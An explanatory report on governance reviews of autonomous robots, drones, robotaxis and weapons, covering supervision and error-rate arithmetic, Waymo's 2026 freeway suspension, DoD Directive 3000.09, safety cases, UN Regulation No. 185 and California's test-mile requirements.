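# Governance Review of Autonomous Robots and Drones: Operating Limits, Human Override and Emergency Stop

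## What is an autonomous system, and what does a review of one decide?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own physical actions without a person commanding each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, robots that carry parcels along pavements and some newer factory robots. Because these machines move among people and can hurt them, they need a governance review before they start work. In the review, a regulator, an operator or an independent assessor decides whether the system may operate, where, under whose supervision and how people can stop it.

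By the end of 2026, some of these machines were in everyday use and others were still being tested. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Drones were delivering parcels and meals to homes in a limited number of places. Humanoid robots were mostly still in factory trials. Sárosi reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) and found that work on safety standards lagged behind the technology. General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, had also begun to control robot bodies, at least in simulation. In a test reported in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

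### One delivery robot, set up in four ways

Engineers distinguish autonomy from automation, an older and wider idea that covers any reduction of human involvement in a task. Designers often automate a task by making the workplace predictable. A welding robot, for instance, corrects its own motor commands by feedback, but engineers have arranged the factory around it. An autonomous robot has to cope with surroundings that nobody arranged for it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive an environment and act in pursuit of objectives without direct outside guidance.

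An autonomous system runs a fast loop of sensing, deciding and acting. In the textbook's example of a small drone, the software looks for objects in about 30 camera frames a second, revises the planned path about 10 times a second and corrects the flight about 200 times a second. No person could approve each correction, but people can keep some of the larger decisions for themselves. Which decisions they keep varies a good deal, even between machines with identical hardware.

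A knee-high robot on six wheels carries groceries from a shop to nearby houses. One afternoon, a van is stopped across the pavement.

If the robot is *automatic*, it follows one fixed route, stops when a sensor detects an obstacle and continues when the way is clear. Its designers chose both responses in advance. It waits behind the van until the van leaves.

If it is *remotely controlled*, a person at a desk watches its camera feed and steers it round the van with a joystick. Under the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, this person is a driver, as is someone who rides on the machine or guides it while walking beside it.

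A *supervised* robot finds its own way around a van, down the kerb and along the edge of the road while a person watches. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) distinguishes systems that need the user's confirmation before every action from systems that act while a user watches and may intervene. The difference is important, but the word "supervised" obscures it. If the person turns away to answer the telephone, a robot that needs confirmation stays behind the van, while one that doesn't rolls into the road.

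When the robot is set up to be *autonomous*, it plans and drives the same detour with nobody watching continuously. One person may look after a whole fleet and be alerted only when a robot cannot find a way through. That person can then give remote assistance, which means advice or permission from a distance while the robot keeps control of its own motion.

Under the definition at the start, the unwatched robot is an autonomous system, and so is the supervised robot that acts unless someone intervenes. The automatic robot and the remotely driven one are not. A robot that needs approval before every move is a borderline case, since a person permits each action but doesn't plan it.

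Even robots that nobody watches constantly have people supporting them. Until now, European law assumed that a mobile machine had a driver or operator, and it set no requirements for machines without one. The new Regulation adds a category called "autonomous mobile machinery" for machines whose essential safety functions work throughout their operating area without an operator's permanent involvement. Where such a machine needs a remote supervisor, that person may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not be able to run while the supervisory function is off. Under these limits, a supervisor could stop the robot behind the van, but telling it which way to go around seems to fall outside the role. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars are "highly automated" and not autonomous, because remote staff help when a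 car runs into difficulty.

### Autonomy belongs to a function in a setting

A machine's autonomy can vary by task and by operating conditions. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) locates a robot vacuum cleaner's autonomy in the choice of when and where to clean, which a person used to make; the cleaning itself is ordinary machinery. The grocery robot might likewise steer itself while a remote employee unlocks the lid. It might also steer itself only by day and have a remote driver after dark.

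In the humanoid test, Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints and three-fingered hands, in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had brought, but no model got a single item of laundry into a washing machine. Both tasks used the same body and software, so a permit for "the robot" would cover a function it performed every time and another it never completed. Because the simulation had no people to injure, even the perfect score is evidence of competence but only weak evidence of safety.

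Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to manage by itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more capability than freedom because a large team of engineers managed them closely to avoid a very costly failure. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine freedom in a situation that exceeds its capabilities. Self-sufficiency and self-directedness are both relative to the situation. A home thermostat, for example, manages its small task well without help but would be no use as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A reviewer can grant or withhold self-directedness, but self-sufficiency is a fact that somebody has to establish for the particular task and place.

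Many industries nevertheless grade autonomy in levels. The scale for cars, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Bradshaw and colleagues object that such levels imply a single scale when there are several. They cite a US Defense Science Board task force, which recommended dropping the debate over levels because a mission consists of many changing functions, each with its own division of work between person and computer. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) reports that some earlier researchers considered discrete levels meaningless or even dangerous, while others thought that knowing a system's level was critical.

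The reasons for using levels of autonomy are mostly legal and administrative. RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a teaching text, argues that a level sets an expectation about who is responsible for sensing, deciding and acting, and that certification and liability can then build on it. This depends on attaching the level to the right thing. SAE attaches its levels to the driving feature in use rather than to the car because, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains, a feature may not always be switched on, or even available. The terms are less settled for drones. RoboticLab reports the European aviation regulator's view that people in the field do not yet share an understanding of them, so a reviewer who reads "fully autonomous" in a drone maker's brochure still has to ask what the drone does alone, and where.

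Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, propose measuring autonomy by how much a system depends on human help to do a task, recover when it goes wrong, and carry on afterwards. A grocery robot that drives itself perfectly but needs a passer-by to set it upright after a fall is autonomous only in the first respect. They also warn that reducing human interventions can save money but make a system less safe if the help was necessary.

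### The working vocabulary

The European Union defines a *hazard* as a potential source of injury or damage to health. The grocery robot's weight and battery are both hazards.

*Risk* combines the probability of an injury with its severity. The same robot poses little risk in an empty depot and much more outside a primary school when lessons end. A lower speed limit reduces the risk, but the hazard, a heavy object on wheels, remains.

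A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine endangers nobody, and which it should reach after a fault or a stop. For the grocery robot, that usually means standing still with the brakes on, though not on a tram track. A drone in mid-air cannot reach a safe state just by switching off.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the stated set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system's makers designed it to work, and they make no promises about how it will work outside them. For the robot, the ODD might be the pavements of two named districts, at walking pace, in daylight and without snow.

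A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It differs from a set of test results because it must include the reasons the results support the claim. For example, a braking trial on dry asphalt supports a claim about braking on wet leaves only if someone can explain why the result applies there.

*Human override* is a person's ability to change, refuse or take over what the machine is doing. Examples include refusing the detour into the road and steering the robot with a joystick. An override is of little use if it arrives after the robot has left the kerb.

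An *emergency stop* is a stop that a person triggers by hand, typically with a red button, when danger has arisen or is about to. The European Union requires one on most machinery, except where it would not lessen the risk, and treats it as a backup to other safeguards, not as a substitute for them. A *protective stop* is triggered automatically by a safety device, for example when someone crosses a light curtain. Both kinds of stop are also categorized by whether and when the power goes off.

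### Three decisions, and who takes them

A product regulator sets the conditions for selling a machine, and the manufacturer has to show that the machine meets them. In Europe, the manufacturer must identify the hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them, taking account of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. This process leads to the CE mark. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, the mark indicates that a machine meets the health and safety requirements and that firms can trade it freely across the internal market.

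Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves. Under the new Regulation, however, an independent assessor must examine products with safety functions whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, such as a person-detector that keeps learning. Assessors have the most power here, because the product cannot go on sale without their certificate. In other cases, an assessor more often gives a judgement that a regulator or operator then acts on.

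The CE mark does not settle whether a particular operator may use a system in a particular place. For example, a town council cannot tell from the mark whether its pavements are wide enough for wheelchairs and grocery robots together. On public roads and in the air, a permit authority usually makes the decision. In California, this is the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which oversees both the testing and the deployment of driverless cars, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Inside a factory, warehouse or hospital, there may be no permit authority, in which case the deploying organisation decides, within its duties as an employer.

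An organisation with a permit must still make this decision, and may be stricter than the authority. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in only five of its 13 operating areas.

A review decides whether a system may continue operating after a change or an incident. A change can be a new sensor, a software update or a move to another district. European law calls a change serious enough to reopen the question of product safety a "substantial modification", and the new Regulation clarifies the term. After an incident, the permit authority and the operator may each act, as both did in November 2026.

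On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways, calling the incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applies only in California, but Waymo voluntarily paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Rides on surface streets continued, as did freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV had thus withdrawn permission for one function in one setting without restricting the others.

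Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and that over more than 270 million driverless miles its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. According to Sataua, Reimer cautioned that the software and vehicles keep changing, which means many of those miles may have been driven by somewhat different versions. The figure is also an average over all roads, so it cannot show how the cars behave at a freeway construction site, which was the issue before the DMV.

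Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, corrective steps and a nationwide pause. Waymo gradually brought freeway rides back from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The DMV says its new restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

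## Why should more autonomy bring a stricter review?

The DMV's order of November 2026 barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, but the order did not cover the same cars when a specialist sat behind the wheel and could brake.

The order fits the general claim that the more a machine does without people, the stricter its review should be. A stricter review may require more evidence, a more senior or more independent decision-maker, or narrower conditions on the permission. In *ARC*, a proposal for certifying robots, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that the evidence should increase with every step in autonomy. They write for Wybe Labs, which drafted two of the three parts of the scheme they recommend and so stands to gain if regulators adopt it.

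The argument for stricter review has five premises. An unsupervised machine has nobody to catch its errors. A software fault is present in every unit of the fleet. The makers cannot list in advance every situation the machine will meet. The machine's behaviour may change with each update. The people around it have not agreed to the risk.

### What a supervisor is worth

Suppose the grocery robot makes a dangerous error, such as rolling off the kerb in front of a car, once every 1,000 hours. If a supervisor catches nine out of ten of these errors, one causes harm every 10,000 hours. Without the supervisor, one causes harm every 1,000 hours. To keep the risk the same, the engineers must make the robot's errors ten times rarer.

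If a machine makes *e* dangerous errors an hour and a supervisor catches a share *c* of them, the rate of harm is *e* × (1 − *c*). Removing the supervisor multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − *c*), which is 2 if the supervisor caught half the errors and 100 if the supervisor caught 99 in 100. A machine with a better supervisor therefore has to improve more before it can work alone.

This makes a supervised robot's accident record misleading. With only one harmful event in 10,000 hours, the robot appears to perform as well as an unsupervised robot would need to. The other nine errors appear only in the log of the supervisor's interventions, so a reviewer has to ask for that log.

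Demonstrating a tenfold improvement in the error rate also takes ten times as long. If errors come at random and a robot runs for *T* hours without one, reviewers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. A claim of one error in 1,000 hours therefore requires about 3,000 hours without an error, and a claim of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000. A single robot working day and night would need almost three and a half years to reach 30,000 hours.

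Eide and Holt's own thresholds show how easily a review can fall short of this. They would require at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before a robot may work near people in a hospital or care home under what they call conditional autonomy. Over 400 hours, that allows one intervention. A robot that needed help three times as often as the limit would still pass by luck about one time in five. Eide and Holt describe their numbers as proposals that nobody has yet validated, and on this arithmetic the trial is too short to establish the intervention rate.

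The tenfold figure applies to the whole machine, not just its steering software. If the robot had an automatic protective stop that caught eight in ten of its errors, harm would occur once in 5,000 hours, and steering errors would only have to halve. The calculation also assumes that a supervisor catches the same share of errors hour after hour, which people may not manage.

### The same fault in every unit

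If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 grocery robots makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the errors are independent, the fleet has one about every ten hours. Staff can deal with each error and learn from it before the next.

Now suppose that all the errors come from one shared fault, which a bad map update triggers in every robot at once. If this happens once in 10,000 hours, the average is the same as before, but the errors arrive 1,000 at a time and overwhelm any remaining human backup. If 50 remote assistants look after 20 robots each, and each call takes two minutes, the last robot in every queue waits 38 minutes.

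Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time, but vehicles that share software can. The three Waymo cars that entered one construction closure on 5 November look more like a single mistake repeated three times, although only the company's engineers could confirm that. Shared software also means that one good update can fix the whole fleet overnight. An average rate of harm doesn't distinguish scattered errors from simultaneous ones, so a reviewer needs to ask about the fleet's worst hour as well as its typical one.

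### Unlisted situations, changing software and bystanders

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) argues that the main problem with autonomous weapons arises because their surroundings trigger them, so the person who switches one on does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The stakes are far lower for a grocery delivery robot, but the shop assistant who sends it out is in a similar position. If a van is parked on the pavement, nobody in the shop knows it is there or what the robot will do when it reaches it.

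Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommend combining three kinds of control to make up for this unpredictability. People can set limits on the machine, such as its tasks, range and hours. They can control its surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the machine and intervene. For the grocery robot, these controls might be a lower top speed, a fenced lane and a person watching the camera feed. Because supervision is only one source of safety, an operator who wants to remove the supervisor can offer tighter limits in exchange.

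Some evidence suggests that the software now entering robots copes poorly with unfamiliar physical situations. Eide and Holt cite ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests from Google DeepMind. One part checks whether an AI model stays within the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use or how far it can reach. When models had to account for the body, the physics and the camera images together, every major model tested violated the constraints at least 30% of the time. These included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, so the figure is probably out of date. Small models that can run on the robot also scored lower than large ones in a data centre, a finding that may have dated less. This gap matters because a robot at the kerb may not have time to wait for a response from a data centre.

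Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier testing. If the robot completes its 30,000 clean hours and then receives new steering software, those hours were recorded with software it no longer uses. Eide and Holt therefore cap autonomy according to how a robot learns. On their scale from A0 (remote control) to A5 (no supervision or limits at all), a robot whose software stays frozen, or changes only through approved updates, can reach A4. One that learns on site can reach A3. One that learns from the rest of its fleet can reach only A2 (supervised work), unless each site approves the changes. They offer no route to A5 because they think no available evidence could support it. A robot that stops meeting the conditions of its permission automatically drops a level, and one that causes an injury needing treatment loses its permission altogether.

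The premise that bystanders never agreed to the risk needs the most care, because it is also true of vehicles with human drivers, such as lorries. But the state tests and licenses lorry drivers on the public's behalf, and a driver can see a child at a crossing and may also be hurt in a crash. An unwatched robot has no driver to test, so its review has to cover what a driving test checks as well as what a vehicle inspection checks.

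### Three objections

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes is the best evidence for the view that strict review can itself lead to deaths. Suppose human drivers on certain routes would be in 100 injury crashes in a year and robotaxis would be in 18. A review that delayed the robotaxis by a year would then lead to 82 more injury crashes.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on what the review might find. If a seriously flawed version would be in 300 crashes before anyone withdrew it, immediate release would lead to fewer crashes on average as long as the chance of such a flaw was below about 29%. After 270 million miles, Waymo can argue that the chance is small. A long review makes most sense for a new company with no record, which cannot assume Waymo's figure of 18 crashes applies to it.

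The 82% figure has limits. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. An average driver is a lower bar than a sober and attentive one. The figure covers injuries, and deaths are so much rarer that even 270 million miles may contain too few for a firm comparison. Waymo also built up its service under California's testing and deployment permits, so the figure cannot show what would have happened without them. The same argument for speed appears in military policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 paper in which the US government argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

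The objection does rule out one form of strictness, keeping a machine off the road entirely until its makers have answered every question. An authority can instead allow the machine first where its mistakes would do little damage, then widen the permission as evidence comes in. The DMV's freeway order used the same approach to narrow a permission.

A second objection is that reviewers should consider consequences, not autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner works unsupervised and often bumps into things, but it needs very little review because the worst likely result is scratched furniture. A remotely driven two-tonne van has almost no autonomy and could kill someone. Eide and Holt overstate the importance of autonomy when they write that a remotely operated robot can cause harm only when its operator does, since brakes can fail and a video link can freeze.

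This objection is largely right, but autonomy still matters. The expected harm from a machine depends on how often it errs, what share of its errors nobody catches, how many people are within reach and how badly it could hurt them. Autonomy mainly affects the share of errors that nobody catches. That share is close to 100% for the vacuum cleaner, but the vacuum cleaner can barely hurt anyone. For two identical vans on the same street, one with an attentive safety driver and one without, the expected harm could differ tenfold.

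Eide and Holt's detailed rules do take account of consequences. Each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site, and experience in a hospital cannot justify work in a private home. The rules allow less autonomy the closer a robot's contact with people. A robot that physically helps a patient must have live supervision however capable it is, and for clinical tasks it may serve only as an instrument in a health worker's charge.

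The third objection is that small companies would find it harder to compete. A company with 1,000 robots could complete the 30,000 clean hours in 30 hours. A company with ten robots would need 3,000 hours, or 125 days of nonstop running, and would have to pay for them before earning anything. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blames earlier administrations both for undue bureaucracy and for making the military dependent on single vendors, although he does not argue that one led to the other.

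Part of the unfairness comes from counting only hours. Thirty hours with a large fleet might include one day's weather and no snow, so a reviewer who also asked for a range of conditions would get better evidence and narrow the large company's lead. Authorities could also let a small company run a few supervised robots while it collects its hours, because a few robots can do less total harm. But the standard for each robot has to stay the same, because a robot that knocks someone down hurts them just as badly whether it is one of ten or one of 1,000.

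A narrower version of the claim holds. Reviews should be stricter when the possible harm is more severe, when more people are exposed to it, and when there is less human backup. A machine's level of autonomy is a reason for reviewers to check what human backup there is, but it is a poor substitute for that check.

### How the Pentagon grades its reviews

Some civilian rules already vary their requirements in this way. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety functions that keep learning, and the requirements in the proposed US drone rule, Part 108, depend partly on how many people live beneath a flight. American weapons policy, however, links autonomy to the reviewer's seniority most explicitly.

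The US military has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If an operator can watch the weapon and halt it, it is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has chosen, as some guided missiles do. The Congressional Research Service points out that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

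All these weapons must pass realistic tests against an adversary who is trying to defeat them. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break it off or ask the operator for further input. Their design must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the US government has said that the right level varies by weapon and situation.

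Autonomous weapons then face two additional reviews by senior officials. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before it enters service, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The first review can stop a bad idea before the department has spent heavily on it. Civilian authorities that first review a machine when it is ready for sale are too late to do this.

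Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
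- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming electronics.

Even this directive's exemptions depend, in effect, on what a system could do to people as well as whether an operator remains. The jamming weapon may be fully autonomous, but it is exempt because it does not use lethal force or target people. The defensive weapons keep a supervisor and have a restricted job. Unarmed machines fall outside the directive, however autonomous they are.

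The exemption for defensive weapons assumes that the operator provides real backup, but it applies to very fast or large attacks, which leave the operator the least time to notice a mistake. If the operator caught one error in ten instead of nine in ten, the same weapon would do nine times as much unintended harm and still be exempt.

The directive requires an approved weapon to go through the two-stage senior review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. The Congressional Research Service adds that a weapon must also be tested again after changes caused by machine learning. A civilian authority could adopt the review rule almost unchanged. For example, a delivery robot that moved from a business park to a school district would need a new review even if its software stayed the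 same.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver.

Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review in the seven years since it was created. When campaigners asked about the review in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still disclosing little about how it applies the review. Congress now receives an annual report on approvals and deployments, but the public cannot tell whether the review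 has ever stopped a weapon. The directive is therefore a useful model for writing a graded rule, but it provides almost no evidence that such a rule prevents harm.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the January 2023 rules may no longer be current.

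The order could push the review either way, because it tells national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also to test AI systems rigorously and make sure that people can monitor and correct them. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

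Congress has meanwhile considered putting the review into law, which would make it harder for the department alone to weaken it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee included this in the draft defence bill it finished on 10 June. The draft explains human judgement in more practical terms than the directive does. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The department would also collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which accident records leave out.

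The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the weapons work as expected against a capable enemy. In its budget request for the same year, the department proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

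## What must be shown before the machine is allowed to operate?

A military or civilian testing office cannot check a machine without a precise statement of what the machine is supposed to do safely. Recent rules on driverless vehicles call for the maker to write that statement as a safety case. A safety case makes a claim about what is safe and where. It also includes the evidence (test results, calculations and records), an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions on which the argument depends.

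### A safety case for a warehouse robot

A warehouse robot carries crates at 1.5 metres a second, about the pace of a brisk walk, through aisles where people are picking goods. Its maker might offer this case:

| Part | What the maker writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | In Warehouse A, the robot stops before it reaches anyone who walks into its path. |
| Argument | The scanner detects people 5 metres away. The robot needs at most 4.2 metres of warning to stop in time. |
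| Evidence on detection | In 1,000 trials with people in varied clothing, the scanner missed nobody. |
| Evidence on braking | In 200 stops with a full load, the robot never took longer than 1.7 seconds. |
| Assumption about the floor | The floor is dry. |
| Assumption about the view (**attack this first**) | Everyone who walks into the robot's path is in the scanner's view from at least 4.2 metres away. |

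The 4.2 metres comes from adding three distances. The robot travels 0.3 metres in the 0.2 seconds it takes to react, then another 1.1 metres in the 1.5 seconds it takes to brake. In those 1.7 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 2.7 metres. The total is just under 4.2 metres.

A reviewer should start with the assumption about the scanner's view, because everything else depends on it and the maker has not tested it. Warehouses are full of tall shelves that can hide a picker until they step out from the end of an aisle one metre in front of the robot. A 5-metre scanner range would not help then, and neither would another thousand trials in an open aisle. The maker could fix the safety case by slowing the robot to 0.3 metres a second near aisle ends, where it would then need only about 0.9 metres of warning.

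A robot that completes 1,000 detection trials without a miss could still have a true miss rate of up to 0.3%, by the arithmetic used earlier for the grocery robot. If people cross its path 400 times a day, it could miss more than one person a day.

A reviewer also has to look for what the claim leaves out. This one covers people who are walking, so it does not cover a picker kneeling at a low shelf. Since the maker chooses both the claim and the evidence, it also helps to list the ways the robot could hurt someone and look for the step in the maker's case that rules each one out.

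### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide requirements for automated driving, which centre on the safety case. The requirements come in two parallel texts because countries let cars onto the market differently. European authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 suits the European approach. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and that those countries recognise one another's approvals. The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into national law.

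Twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for the template, and three countries abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, so the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead put its entry into force about a month away.

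Both texts cover vehicles that do all the driving within a stated ODD, including those that hand control back to a driver when they reach its limits. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and correcting hazards from the first design until the vehicles leave service. Internal and independent auditors check the system periodically. A regulator can read only a fraction of the evidence, so it has to know whether the process that produced the rest is sound.

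The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, because each method has a different weakness. A simulator can run a child's dash from behind a bus 10,000 times with small variations, but the results depend on how accurately it models the child, the road and the cameras. Track tests use real brakes and rain, but staff stage every scene. Public roads produce situations nobody planned, but dangerous ones are rare. A June 2026 amendment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation tool.

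The manufacturer then assembles the results into a safety case for the authority or its assessor. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, which describes the draft text, authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or more tests. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and must investigate and report safety-relevant events. Each vehicle carries a data recorder. A May 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, specified camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. Investigators can use such a record to compare a crash with what the safety case predicted.

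None of these requirements sets a numerical safety threshold. An automated vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver and must pose no "unreasonable risk". Sidley quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means automated driving system. Avoiding a single figure makes sense because a shuttle at walking pace and a lorry on a motorway present very different dangers. But without one, two authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions. Where countries recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer could take its case to the more lenient authority and then sell in the stricter one's country.

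A guidance document should narrow these differences by explaining what evidence each requirement calls for. However, the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). By then, Regulation No. 185 should have been in force for more than a month.

The EU's rules for driverless vehicles are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests, in a footnote, a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify another measure. It also sets pass-or-fail tests. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Tests like these are easy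 to check, but a manufacturer can tune a vehicle to pass them, which is one reason the regulation also requires a safety argument covering other situations.

Governments were already working on gaps in the UN texts in the autumn of 2026. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs found that some requirements in No. 185 had no instructions for assessing them, and some instructions matched no requirement. Japan raised a deeper problem with end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the steering angle. The warehouse robot's case works because the maker can test detection and braking separately. An end-to-end system may have no separate detector to test, and Japan pointed out that its decisions are hard to explain or reproduce after a crash. The European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan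 for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN texts cover cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, but pavement robots do not fit the existing categories. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that delivery robots may need their own category. For now, the grocery robot's makers would have to satisfy other rules.

### California's test miles and the rule of three

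California requires both a safety case and a minimum test distance. Under its rules of 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

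The company must also describe its safety case. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so companies must explain which standards and methods they applied. They must show how their evidence supports the case, but they need not submit all of that evidence. This makes the review manageable but less rigorous. A reviewer with only a description of the warehouse robot's case could spot the blind corner but not a mistake in how the maker ran its 1,000 trials.

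The 95% limit applied earlier to the grocery robot's hours, which statisticians call the rule of three, can also be used to work out how much 50,000 miles can establish. If a car has a small probability *p* of a dangerous event in any one mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*). This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the limit after *n* miles without an event is about 3/*n* events per mile.

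| Miles without an event | Highest rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (one light-vehicle phase) | one event in 16,700 miles |
| 500,000 (one heavy-vehicle phase) | one event in 167,000 miles |
| 3.9 million | 77 events in 100 million miles |
| 275 million | 1.09 events in 100 million miles |

The last two rows use American drivers' rates of reported injuries and deaths from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. To show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 5,500 times California's 50,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not settle the question by test driving alone before the cars went on sale.

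The state's required test distance can still expose a bad system. A car that made a dangerous error every 5,000 miles on average would have almost no chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. If it averaged one every 50,000 miles, it would have a 37% chance, so a clean run would be weak evidence against that error rate. The higher figure for heavy vehicles makes sense because a lorry can do more damage, but even 500,000 clean miles would rule out only errors that are far more frequent than fatal crashes.

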